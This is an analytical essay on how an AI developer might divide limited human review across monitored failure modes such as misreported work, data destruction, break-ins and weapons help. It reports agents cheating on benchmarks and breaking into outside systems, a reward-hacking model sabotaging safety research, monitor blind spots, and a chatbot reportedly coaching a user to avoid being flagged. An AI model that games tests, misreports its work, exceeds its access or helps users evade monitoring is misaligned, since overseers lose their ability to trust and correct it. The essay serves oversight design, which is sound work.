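Coverage figures usually measure the share of traffic monitored, which can be misleading because the unmonitored traffic may not be a random sample. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the 0.1% of internal coding traffic that OpenAI wasn't monitoring in March was mainly in bespoke or local setups. For the invented developer, 0.1% would be 1,000 sessions a week. If those sessions contained 5% of mode C's cases, they would be 50 times as risky as the average session, and the developer would miss 5% of its break-ins while monitoring 99.9% of its sessions.

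### Inspecting the sessions that look safe

The points scheme was designed for classical BSE. Two other forms, H-type and L-type, were discovered only because European countries were also testing cattle that nobody suspected of having the disease. These forms mostly affect animals over eight years old, and their origin is still unclear. The scheme gave no points for testing a healthy animal over nine and 0.1 for a dead one, so a country testing only to earn points would have had little reason to test older cattle. Nielsen and colleagues expect the EU's current testing to find about 20 H-type and L-type cases between 2025 and 2029, and essentially no classical cases.

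An AI developer can have the same blind spot if it inspects only what its monitors flag. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity its activation probes don't flag for inspection, because it is still testing whether the probes can detect unknown kinds of misalignment.

If the invented developer did the same, about 50,000 randomly chosen, apparently harmless sessions a week would reach its model-based reviewer. If a new type of failure occurred in one session in 10,000 and the probes missed it every time, this random sample would contain about five cases a week, and the developer would have a good chance of learning about the problem within days. A failure as rare as mode C would appear in the sample about once every four years.

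Random sampling is much more likely to catch a failure that involves many sessions at once. If OpenAI's monitors had been running during the Hugging Face attack, a random 5% sample of the roughly 700 agents' runs would have included about 35 of them.

Random selection helps only if the reviewer notices that something is wrong in the session. OpenAI's model-based reviewer looks for particular kinds of misconduct, so it could miss other kinds of failure. People may be better at spotting unfamiliar failures, but they can read far less. If the invented developer set aside 25 of its 500 weekly reviews for random sessions, it would review 1,300 a year. That would give it a 95% chance of reviewing a session with any given failure that occurs in at least one in about 430 sessions.

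### Eva at the Greek border

Inspecting a fixed random share of AI activity makes no use of what the developer already knows. When Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, it had far fewer COVID-19 tests than arrivals, so it used a system called Eva to decide whom to test. *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes the system.

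Before arriving, travellers filled in a form with details such as their age, sex and where they were coming from. Eva sorted them into groups and estimated each group's infection rate from recent results at the border. It then gave many of the next day's tests to the groups with the highest estimates and some to groups with little data. As new results came in, it revised the estimates.

Suppose Greece had tested 1,000 people from one group and found five infections, a rate of 0.5%, and had tested 20 people from another group and found none. By the rule of three, the second group's rate could still be as high as 15%. A few more tests would reveal much more in the second group than in the first, and if its rate turned out to be high, Greece could act within days. Statisticians call this kind of trade-off a bandit problem, after the gambler who has to work out which slot machine pays best while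 playing them.

Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and two to four times as many at the height of the season. It also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based on countries' published epidemic figures, which were a poor guide to who was infected at the border. These comparisons come from models because Greece didn't run a full experiment with random testing alongside Eva. But even the lowest estimate would be a valuable gain for a country that had run out of tests.

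Eva could learn because infections were common enough to turn up every day, at roughly a few per 1,000 travellers. The invented developer could use the same method for mode A (misreporting finished work), sorting sessions by task, tool or customer. The method would fail for mode C, because even if the developer used every review on the riskiest group, it would most likely see no case in a year and have nothing to learn from.

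The developer could learn from precursors instead, such as its agents' twice-weekly escapes onto the internet. A monitor that reads all sessions might confirm most of these escapes, and a year's worth would be enough to show which teams, tools or kinds of task they come from. For D (real help towards a mass-casualty weapon), even precursors may be too rare to learn from, and the developer would have to choose its groups by judgement.

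### Searching without a list

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, offer a way to look for failures that nobody has described yet. Their tool compares groups of agents and shows people what one group does much more often than the others. It works in five steps:

1. Split each agent's run into single actions, such as a command or a file edit.
2. Have a language model summarise each action and its apparent purpose in general terms, leaving out details of the project.
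3. Convert the summaries to numbers and plot them on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
4. At each point on the map, subtract the average density of the other groups' actions from the density of this group's actions.
5. Suggest an order for review that favours distinctive areas but keeps moving to new parts of the map.

With *K* groups, the difference for group *g* at point *p* is:

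Δ*g*(*p*) = *fg*(*p*) − (sum of the other groups' densities at *p*) / (*K* − 1)

Here *fg*(*p*) is the density of group *g*'s actions. A large positive value marks an action the group takes unusually often. The action may be innocent, so a person has to judge it.

The tool found a flaw in Commit0, a coding benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that has been removed from a project. The project's version history still contained the original code, and some agents copied it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

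A monitor told only to look for suspicious behaviour might have missed this. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar trick from another benchmark, the model classified the action as routine. It identified the problem only after reading a report that described the exploit.

Hodoscope also saved a lot of reading. Across three benchmarks, the first confirmed case of cheating came 1st, 3rd and 4th on average in the order it suggested, compared with 6th, 29th and 91st in random order. Zhong and colleagues report a 6- to 23-fold reduction in effort.

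However, those forms of cheating were fairly common. On the benchmark where random review was slowest, 1.1% of the actions were misbehaviour. The team warns that a failure in a single run may not form a visible cluster, and that the tool loses much of its advantage when every group misbehaves equally often. The tool would probably miss an isolated case of mode C, but it would probably reveal a few hundred agents posting on an improvised message board if the developer had an ordinary set of runs to compare them with.

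Describing newly found failures to a monitor can make it worse at catching them. When the researchers gave monitors six examples of cheating, the share of cheating caught rose from 36% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 86% to 58% for GPT-5.4-mini, with each model allowed to flag 5% of honest runs. They suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus on particular tricks. A developer should therefore retest a monitor after giving it new examples, including on the failures it already caught.

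### Reports from outside

Health agencies also find new threats through event-based surveillance, in which officials collect rumours, news stories and doctors' messages about anything odd, then check them. Ordinary disease surveillance instead counts cases of listed diseases. On 30 December 2019, ProMED, an email service for outbreak reports, circulated news of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. COVID-19 didn't have a name yet, so no agency could have been counting cases of it.

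AI developers get reports of this kind too. OpenAI's staff took four days to connect Hugging Face's announcement with their own agents. They might have done so sooner if someone at OpenAI had the job of checking whether each such announcement could involve the company.

Users are a much larger source. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using reasoning models to search real conversations for signs that the user was badly served. People rephrase, object or give up when a model fails them, sometimes without realising what went wrong. The reasoning models use these reactions to identify the failure and its cause, so nobody has to list it beforehand.

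This should work well for misreported work (A) and destroyed data (B), where the user is the victim and will eventually have reason to complain. It is less promising for C, where the victim is an outsider who never sees the conversation. For D it could be misleading, because a user who gets real help with a weapon has good reason to be satisfied.

Some preparation is useful whatever the failure turns out to be. The World Health Organization added Disease X to its research priorities in 2018, partly to encourage work on vaccines and tests that scientists could adapt quickly to an unfamiliar pathogen. OpenAI has since built something comparable for its own research, a "Control Room" that can halt a workload's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI put the control in the systems that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project having its own shutdown method.

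## Dividing the budget between common and catastrophic failures

Suppose the invented developer now has a monitor for each of its four failure modes and a good idea of where to look. Its staff can still review only 500 sessions a week, and every review of misreported work (mode A) leaves one fewer for weapons help (mode D). The developer averts the most loss when the last review on each failure averts the same amount. If the last review on break-ins (mode C) averted 10 units and the last one on A averted 5, moving a review from A to C would gain 5 units, and the developer should keep moving reviews until the two amounts were equal.

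They become equal because the more sessions people have read in search of one failure, the more likely they are to have found it already, and the less the next session adds.

### A formula from search theory

Navies had the same problem when they had few aircraft to hunt submarines over a large area of sea. Koopman (1953), in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, worked out how to divide limited effort between two related tasks, and Koopman (1957) included this in a general theory of search.

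Let *k* be the small chance that one review finds a failure that is there to be found. If reviews succeed or fail independently, *x* reviews all miss it with probability (1 − *k*)^*x*, which is close to exp(−*kx*). The chance of detection is therefore:

detection = 1 − exp(−*kx*)

Let *V* be the preventable loss, the part of the expected loss that timely detection would avert. Then *x* reviews avert *V*(1 − exp(−*kx*)), and one more review averts about *Vk* exp(−*kx*). At the best division this last amount is the same for every failure. Calling it λ and solving for *x* gives:

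*x* = (1/*k*) ln(*Vk*/λ)

If *Vk* is below λ, the failure gets no reviews, because even the first would avert less than λ. The developer sets λ so that the reviews add up to 500.

| Failure mode | Expected weekly loss | Preventable loss, *V* | *k* | Loss averted by the first review, *Vk* | Best number of reviews | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misreporting finished work | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 37 | 31% |
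| B: destroying a user's data | 5,000 | 2,000 | 0.01 | 20 | 106 | 65% |
| C: breaking into an outside system | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0.01 | 40 | 175 | 83% |
| D: real help towards a mass-casualty weapon | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.002 | 10 | 182 | 31% |

The values of *V* and *k* are assumptions. A *k* of 0.01 is realistic only if reviewers read sessions that a monitor has already picked out, since a random session would almost never contain a break-in. D has a lower *k* because people who want a weapon hide their purpose. C's preventable share is 80%, rather than the 50% used earlier to value its alarms, because it assumes a faster response. A happens 5,000 times a week, too often for 37 reviews to catch each case, so "detection" has to mean finding a cause that the developer can fix everywhere.

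D gets the most reviews because its returns fall more slowly, although its first review is worth no more than A's. After 100 reviews each, the next review would avert 3.7 units on A and 8.2 on D. Being hard to find therefore raises D's share up to a point, then lowers it. If *k* for D were 0.001, its share would drop to about 65 reviews, and at 0.0007 it would get none. Nobody can measure *k* for a failure that has never happened, so it is a weak basis for allocating the largest share of the budget.

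At the best division, λ is about 6.9 units, which is what the developer gives up for each review it uses elsewhere. Setting aside 25 reviews for random sessions reduces the averted loss by about 180 units a week, under 3% of what the 500 reviews avert. The random share is worthwhile if it averts at least that much loss from failures nobody has listed. Wintle and colleagues (2010) similarly find that broad surveillance in ecology is defensible if it is more likely than targeted monitoring to reveal something unknown, and if such discoveries are worth substantially more than what the targeted design would deliver.

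### The formula in the field

Ecologists use the same formula to look for pests. Hauser and McCarthy (2009), in *Streamlining 'search and destroy'*, argued that surveyors should consider where an invader is most likely to be, how easy it is to find, and the benefit of finding it. Hauser, McCarthy and colleagues applied this to orange hawkweed, a European weed, on the Bogong High Plains in Australia, in their slides *Resource allocation for efficient environmental management*. They ranked each site by the probability that the weed is there, multiplied by the efficiency of the search and the cost of missing the weed. No site had more than about a 5% chance of containing hawkweed, and the best search time ranged from zero to 20 minutes per four hectares.

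A paper with the same title, by McCarthy, Thompson and colleagues (2010), covers a threat closer to mode D. The H5N1 strain of bird flu was spreading in Thai poultry, and a mutation could have started a human pandemic. Thailand could sample 100,000 flocks across 7,410 sub-districts. In a sub-district with the virus, sampling one flock had about a 0.4% chance of finding it. The formula assigned up to 146 flocks to the riskiest sub-districts and none to those below a relative risk of about 0.56. This allocation would have reduced the number of sub-districts with undetected outbreaks by roughly 10%, compared with 5% if samples were spread equally. Even the best allocation would have missed most outbreaks, and the researchers stress that Thailand still depended on farmers noticing sick birds.

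For the invented developer, the formula gains less over an equal split. Giving each failure 125 reviews would avert about 6,100 units a week, compared with about 6,450 under the best division. If the estimates are right, an equal split averts about 5% less than the best division.

The exponential curve is also an assumption. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) thought it fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks elsewhere. The curve makes the first review the most productive, which is probably wrong for some AI failures. For example, one conversation from an influence campaign may look innocent until a reviewer has seen 20 others like it. The first few reviews then achieve almost nothing, and spreading reviews thinly over many failures could detect none of them.

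### What a tenfold error does

The estimate for D's base rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and then the best division changes completely.

| D's real rate | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower than estimated | 97 | 167 | 236 | 0 |
| As estimated | 37 | 106 | 175 | 182 |
| Ten times higher than estimated | 0 | 0 | 7 | 493 |

Errors in *V* change how reviews are allocated only if they are proportionally larger for some failures than for others. Multiplying all four values of *V* by ten also multiplies λ by ten, which leaves the allocation unchanged. Guillera-Arroita, Hauser and McCarthy (2014) found this for Hauser and McCarthy's model when the budget is binding, in *Optimal surveillance strategy for invasive species management when surveys stop after detection*. The developer's errors will differ between failures because it can count A but largely has to guess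 D.

### Choosing a rule

The simplest response is to average the plausible rates and keep minimising expected loss. With the three expert estimates from earlier, the formula gives D about 396 reviews, C 87, B 18 and A none. But a single expert with a high estimate can determine the result. If the highest estimate had been one in 100 million instead of one in a billion, D would take all 500 reviews.

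A guaranteed minimum number of reviews for D guards against the opposite mistake. Suppose the developer believes the low rate, which would give D no reviews, but reserves 50 for it anyway. Compared with giving D none, this averts about 160 fewer units a week if the low rate is right and about 4,550 more if the high rate is right. The potential loss is small for one failure, but reserving 50 reviews for each of ten catastrophic failures would use the whole budget. Fifty reviews also give only a 10% chance of detecting D, and managers could easily mistake a small programme for real protection.

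Spending all 500 reviews on D would lose three times as much on the other failures as it gains on D, measured in the developer's own units. It would raise D's chance of detection from 31% to 63%, but D happens about once in 190 years, so the extra reviews would catch one more case roughly every 590 years. Meanwhile, break-ins and destroyed data would go unreviewed. Some people would choose this division anyway, because they think no amount of convenience can make up for mass deaths and so give catastrophe absolute priority. Those who reject the developer's units won't be persuaded by this comparison. But almost any failure has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so if every such chance came first, the developer couldn't use this rule to decide where to stop.

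A developer that minimises worst-case regret does not have to say how likely each rate is. Regret is the extra loss the developer could have averted if it had known the true rate. For rates between a tenth and ten times the estimate, the division with the smallest maximum regret gives D about 367 reviews, C 101, B 32 and A none. Its regret is at most about 2,500 units a week, compared with up to 11,400 for the division based on the best estimate. But the division depends on the range the developer chooses. If the range included the possibility that D is 100 times as common as estimated, D's share would rise to about 485 reviews, however unlikely that rate was.

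| Rule | Reviews for A, B, C, D | Averted if D is ten times rarer | Averted if the estimate is right | Averted if D is ten times commoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 97, 167, 236, 0 | 5,900 | 5,900 | 5,900 |
| Low estimate, at least 50 for D | 81, 150, 219, 50 | 5,700 | 6,100 | 10,400 |
| Equal split | 125 each | 5,100 | 6,100 | 16,100 |
| Best estimate | 37, 106, 175, 182 | 5,100 | 6,400 | 20,200 |
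| Smallest worst-case regret | 0, 32, 101, 367 | 3,300 | 5,700 | 29,100 |
| Average of the three estimates | 0, 18, 87, 396 | 2,900 | 5,400 | 30,000 |
| Absolute priority for D | 0, 0, 0, 500 | 300 | 3,200 | 31,600 |

McCarthy and colleagues suggest maximising the chance of an acceptable result instead. They tested this on a yearly budget of $310 million for protecting plants in 34 regions. Saving the most species on average meant funding only eight regions, and the Tropical Andes received all the money for ten years running. Maximising the chance of some benefit gave 13 regions more than 1% of the funds each. In the developer's case, anyone who wanted to be sure of averting at least 5,000 units a week would choose one of the first four rows. The danger is that the developer may judge what is acceptable by a normal week, when D doesn't happen. If it maximised its chance of a good year, it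 would give D nothing.

The economist Martin Weitzman made a more radical argument in 2009, about climate change. When people must estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, the probabilities fall slowly as the outcomes get more extreme, so the distribution has a fat tail. If the harm grows faster than the probability falls, the expected loss is infinite, and society should be willing to pay almost anything to reduce the risk. William Nordhaus replied that this conclusion requires special assumptions, including that people's welfare falls without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck showed that if the harm has a limit, a risk with a thin tail can justify as much spending as one with a fat tail. He and Ian Martin later pointed out that averting every catastrophe may not be worthwhile, even if averting any one of them alone would be.

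For D, the harm and the rate both have limits, so the expected loss can't be infinite, but some of Weitzman's problem remains. Suppose the developer assigns a 90% probability to its estimated rate, 9% to a rate ten times higher, 0.9% to a rate 100 times higher, and so on. Each step adds the same amount to the expected loss. If the developer stops after those three rates, D gets about 350 reviews. If it continues to a million times the estimate, roughly the highest rate consistent with a year of clean random reviews, D gets about 455. The extra reviews come entirely from rates that the developer considers very unlikely but cannot rule out.

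The average and regret rules both put most of the reviews on D, because neglecting D when it is common loses up to 25,700 units a week, while overprotecting it when it is rare loses at most about 5,500. If A gets no human reviews, the developer could still act on its alarms automatically, for example by telling the user that the agent may not have run the tests, since 82% of A's alarms are real with the monitor described earlier.

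Better information about the true rate would help more than a better rule for dividing the budget. If the three rates are equally likely, knowing the true one would help avert about 1,900 more units a week, which exceeds what all the reviews of A and B avert under the best estimate. The staged weapons requests described earlier would provide part of that information.

### The accident pyramid

All this assumes that reviews of A and B do nothing to prevent C and D. Many safety managers have believed the opposite. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, wrote that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Drawn as a pyramid with major injuries at the top, the figures suggested that a company could reduce major injuries by preventing the more common accidents below them. If that held for AI, the developer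 could concentrate on failures that happen every day, see the results within weeks, and be protected from catastrophes without monitoring for them separately.

The ratio can't prove this. The developer's failures also form a pyramid, with 5,000 cases of A, 50 of B and 0.1 of C in an average week, and would do so even if they were unrelated. Heinrich's original records are also unavailable, as the safety engineer Fred Manuele has complained, so nobody can check how Heinrich got his numbers.

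Later evidence is mixed. Between the early 1990s and 2010, the rate of recorded injuries in US private industry fell by more than half, while the rate of deaths at work fell by only about a third. A study of seven large companies by the consultancy BST and its partners found that only about a fifth of injuries could have been fatal or life-changing. But Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore reported in 2018 that, among more than 25,000 US mining establishments, those with more minor incidents were more likely to have a later death. A badly run mine probably has more of both, so minor incidents are useful for finding badly run mines, but preventing sprained ankles won't necessarily prevent roof collapses.

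The BST result suggests a workable compromise, which is to track the minor incidents that could have killed someone. A cut from a kitchen knife and a near fall from a roof may both count as minor, but only the near fall could have been fatal. Such incidents are precursors, which nuclear regulators also track.

### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to set up an independent panel. Former Secretary of State James Baker chaired the panel, which examined all five of BP's US refineries (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

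The panel distinguished personal safety hazards, such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time, from process safety hazards, such as leaks, corrosion, excessive pressure and failed equipment, which can release chemicals or cause explosions. BP had concentrated on personal safety and improved it significantly. It took its falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was also acceptable, which the panel said gave it a "false sense of confidence".

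Better indicators were available. The panel found that BP's system didn't ensure that refineries promptly met the company's own standards for equipment inspections, critical alarms, emergency shutdown devices and near-miss investigations. According to the Department of Energy's *Safety Culture Weakness Cited in BP Accident* (2007), BP tracked some measures relevant to process safety but failed to understand or accept what they showed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP's executives to adopt new indicators and a better incident reporting system.

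The panel's report shows that, at five sites, a large company with plenty of safety staff mistook progress on common accidents for progress on rare ones. The report can't show that attention to injuries led to the explosion, because the panel's mandate kept it from investigating the cause. The panel also thought that headquarters had overloaded refinery workers with well-meant initiatives, which may have weakened process safety.

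An AI developer could repeat the mistake with a chart of misreported tasks. If A fell by half in a year, the chart would look excellent, but D's rate could have doubled in that time without changing the chart.

### Which AI failures share causes

Whether a case of A is a plausible precursor of C depends on why the agent misreported its work. An agent that invents test results because it can't pass the tests is under much the same pressure as the agents that broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on unsolvable tasks, so its false report is a plausible precursor. An agent that loses track of a long task and wrongly believes it ran the tests isn't under that pressure, so its false report is still a case of A but not a plausible precursor of C.

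Some experimental evidence suggests that common failures can share a cause with much worse ones. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including by sabotaging AI safety research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, although the model went on cheating. So two models that cheat equally often can still differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and counting cases of cheating would not reveal the difference.

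Data destruction (B) shares a cause with C when an agent has seen a restriction and worked around it, but not when the agent deletes the wrong folder because of a typo. D has little in common with the other three because it starts with a person who wants to do harm. It most resembles successful attempts to get milder forbidden answers, which none of the four failure modes covers.

The developer could check its own records for these links. Its agents reach the internet without permission about 104 times a year. If these escapes were unrelated to A, about one in 200 would come from a session that also contained A, or one every two years. If the developer found 20 such escapes in a year, sessions with A would be nearly 40 times as likely as the average session to contain an escape, and reading more sessions with A would make sense even for someone who cared only about break-ins.

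A link like this changes the division. If investigating A also averted 400 units of other losses a week, its *V* would rise from 1,000 to 1,400, and its share from 37 reviews to about 66. The formula handles such links only roughly, because it adds up each activity's benefits separately. McCarthy and colleagues list interactions between activities among the problems their method has yet to address.

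### Australia's biosecurity budget

Australia has spent more than a decade trying to divide its biosecurity budget this way. In 2012–13 its biosecurity system handled 16.2 million air passengers and 187 million mail articles, according to Burgman's *Risk-return in biosecurity*. Any of them could have carried one of tens of thousands of pests. The law aims for very low risk, explicitly not zero, so officials have to decide which risks to leave alone.

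The agriculture department built a tool for this called the Risk Return Resource Allocation model. An Australian Senate committee report describes it as a decision guide that calculates the risks and costs of investing in specified control scenarios. An official might compare the present level of mail screening with a lower one to see how much risk the saving would add. The model informed the department's advice on investments, but people still had to come up with the scenarios. *Decision-making*, from CEBRA, the University of Melbourne biosecurity risk centre that works with the department, describes the model in the same terms.

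Using the model day to day proved harder. CEBRA later began work on an improved tool for allocating inspectors and other staff in real time, because the existing arrangements were "unsustainable" and too slow for a changing environment. In 2021 the Australian National Audit Office assessed how well the department responded to people and companies that broke biosecurity rules. According to the trade news site Beef Central, the audit found no established framework for assessing and managing risk across the biosecurity system. Officers had sometimes mistakenly released travellers carrying risky material. The audit was about enforcement and doesn't show that the model's calculations were wrong, but a department can have a sophisticated allocation model while its front-line staff work without a common view of risk.

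Comparing scenarios also does not show what an additional dollar would achieve. CEBRA's *Value added* describes a newer model that measures the value of different levels of intervention, so that the department can move resources away from activities with low returns. This is another form of the equal-last-review principle.

Economists Kompas, Chu and colleagues (2019) worked through a small version of this problem in *Budgeting and portfolio allocation for biosecurity measures*. They divided a budget between four threats to Australia: foot-and-mouth disease in livestock, red imported fire ants, papaya fruit fly and orange hawkweed. They first found the best spending on each threat with no budget limit, then removed $1,000 at a time from whichever activity would lose the least. The table gives the results in millions of dollars a year.

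| Total budget | Foot-and-mouth disease | Fire ants | Fruit fly | Hawkweed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.4 (no limit) | 15.1 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Foot-and-mouth disease is Australia's equivalent of mode D. Kompas and colleagues assumed that without extra prevention it would enter the country about once in 50 years, and that each outbreak would cost at least $5.7 billion in lost trade. If the total budget is large enough, foot-and-mouth disease gets over half of it. If the budget is $10 million, it gets only 12%, because each dollar spent on it returns $1.40 on average, less than for any other funded activity.

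The hypothetical developer would see the same pattern. If it halved its budget to 250 reviews, D's share would fall from 182 to 26, while C's would fall only from 175 to 144. With a budget of about 208 reviews, D would get none. A manager who trims the monitoring budget a little each year and reruns the formula could therefore stop monitoring for D, the worst failure, without deciding to.

In the economists' answer, all the foot-and-mouth money goes to keeping the disease out and none to active surveillance, because a dollar of surveillance would avert only 14 cents of losses. Farmers would notice an outbreak after about 23 days without it. Regular milk testing could cut that to 19 days, but it would cost $1.25 million every year for a disease that arrives twice a century, and most of the trade loss would occur even if an outbreak were found early.

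The comparison with D is imperfect, because nobody can count on noticing a weapons plot in time without a monitor. But the developer should at least estimate how much loss better safeguards would avert. It estimated that its safeguards fail in one of 100 serious attempts to get weapons help. Cutting that rate to one in 200 would halve D's expected loss and avert 5,000 units a week, as much as its reviewers could avert if they caught every case.

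## Deciding which alarms people read first

After the hypothetical developer divides its 500 weekly reviews among the failure modes, its staff still have to choose which alarms to read first. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spread in less than 13 hours, so if staff take a week to read an alarm for mode C (breaking into an outside system), they will prevent almost none of the harm, however accurate the monitor is.

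### What a long queue does

Delays grow well before alarms outnumber reviews, because alarms come in bursts and some take longer to check than others. In the simplest queueing model, if λ alarms arrive a week at random times and a team can check μ a week, the team finishes checking an alarm an average of 1/(μ − λ) weeks after it arrives. The table applies this formula to the developer's 500 reviews and assumes that staff work around the clock.

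| Alarms a week | Average time until staff have checked an alarm |
|---|---|
| 400 | 1.7 hours |
| 450 | 3.4 hours |
| 490 | 17 hours |
| 499 | 1 week |

Going from 450 alarms to 490 makes the delay five times as long and pushes it past the 13 hours that the agents needed.

If staff can read 500 alarms a week and 600 arrive, reading them in order adds 100 a week to the backlog. After a year the backlog is 5,200 alarms, and a new one waits more than ten weeks. The developer would then catch no break-ins in time, even though the monitor's recall in tests would still be 90%. Staff would do better to read the newest alarms first and drop any that are more than a day old, because they would then read about five in six within a day of arrival.

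OpenAI seems to have had a queue of this kind. The Observer, a British newspaper, reported months-long delays in the team that reviews users' threats of violence. The team had between 12 and 60 people for about 1.2 billion weekly users, or one reviewer for every 20 million to 100 million users. If only one user in a million set off an alarm each week, each reviewer would get 20 to 100 new cases a week, some of which would require carefully reading long conversations.

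### Tumbler Ridge

Reviewing an alarm quickly doesn't help if the reviewers' employer then decides not to act. According to police, on February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and six people at the local secondary school, five of them students, before killing herself. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

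O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, human reviewers examined it, and OpenAI banned it. The company didn't tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", its test for a referral.

Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that some employees thought Van Rootselaar's accounts of gun violence might point to a real attack. They argued for alerting the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. At the time, the company typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year. Its investigators wanted to refer far more, but its lawyers wanted to give users more privacy.

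OpenAI also pointed out that an unannounced police visit can badly distress a young person and their family. That harm is real, and most referrals would probably be false alarms. In another case, the company chose not to report a Texas teenager who had described shooting his classmates in a detailed role-play, and employees know of no violence by him since. But review capacity can't explain so few referrals, since even ten times as many would have come to less than one a day worldwide.

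The families' lawyers and OpenAI disagree about who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on 30 complaints alleging that officials responsible for public relations overruled the safety team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls this false. Outsiders can't settle the matter yet because OpenAI is challenging an order to give British Columbia's privacy commissioner documents about the case (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

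In June 2025, detection worked and the threshold for action was the weak point. Detection later failed too, when Van Rootselaar opened a second account that OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* relays a report by the American magazine Mother Jones that, on this account, ChatGPT had advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction so that she would "never get flagged again". A ban without a referral can leave a developer knowing less about a dangerous user than before, because the user may return in a form that the monitor doesn't detect.

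OpenAI has since loosened its test for referrals. It will now consider one even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who come back, and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) adds that the company investigates the most worrying cases in more depth and rates their risk against structured criteria.

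A developer that lowers its threshold should go back through the cases it closed under the old one. In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would do this, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company didn't specifically confirm it. By late September, Solomon's office said that OpenAI had undertaken a review of past cases, but that it was too early to call its measures sufficient. Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to the company's protocols by April, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*, and was still examining its practices in late September.

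### Four orders for one queue

Most queues start out as first come, first served. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) compares this rule with three others by simulating a regulator that receives more reports of AI risks than it can handle.

In the simulation, ordinary users send about 25 reports a month, organised crowdsourcing projects 12 and experts 5. Each report has a review cost, a potential damage *d*, and an "accessibility" *a* between 0 and 1, which is how easily someone could run into the problem or exploit it. Expert reports tend to cost more to review and describe rarer, more harmful problems. The priority of a report is:

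priority = log(1 + *a* × *d*)

The regulator observes the flow of reports for three months, and then has half the capacity it would need to handle them all. The researchers ran each rule 100 times over 15 simulated months. The fourth column of the table is the second divided by the third.

| Rule | Average damage per report handled | Average review cost | Damage per unit of cost | What tends to wait |
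|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 | 21 | Experts' concerns, such as alignment |
| Random order | 205 | 8.2 | 25 | Experts' concerns |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 | 50 | Users' concerns, such as poor content moderation |
| Priority with diversity | 458 | 9.7 | 47 | Users' concerns, but less so |

The diversity rule multiplies each report's priority by a score for how much the report adds to the range of risks already covered. It looks like the best of the four rules for most purposes. Per unit of review effort, it addresses only about 5% less damage than the pure priority rule, and it covers more kinds of problem.

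Cebrian and colleagues then added a feedback loop. A source becomes more willing to report when the regulator handles a large share of its reports, and less willing when the regulator handles few. Handling reports about a type of risk also makes that risk less common, while neglected risks become more common again. Under the priority rules, experts report more and users report less. Security and alignment problems decline, but content moderation and user-experience problems return, and the regulator hears less about them because fewer reports come from users. A fall in complaints could therefore mean either that a problem has gone away or that people have given up reporting it.

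The researchers built much of this result into the model by allowing only users to report content moderation problems and only experts to report alignment problems, and by making the experts' reports more damaging. The simulation shows how such a loop would work but can't show how strong it is in any real agency.

The priority formula can also undervalue catastrophes, because the rule adds up the logarithms and picks the batch with the highest total. Three reports with *a* × *d* of 100 have a combined priority of 13.8, while a single report at 100,000 has a priority of 11.5. If the serious report takes as long to review as the other three together, the rule drops it, although it describes over 300 times as much expected damage. Logarithms are useful for ranking failures one at a time, since they don't change the order, but a developer choosing a batch should add up *a* × *d* instead.

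The team also tried the first-come and priority rules on about 152,000 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content. The priority rule again reached the serious cases earlier. But they scored damage by how toxic the language was, and a polite technical question about a pathogen would score close to zero. Mode D (real help towards a mass-casualty weapon) would therefore go to the back of the queue.

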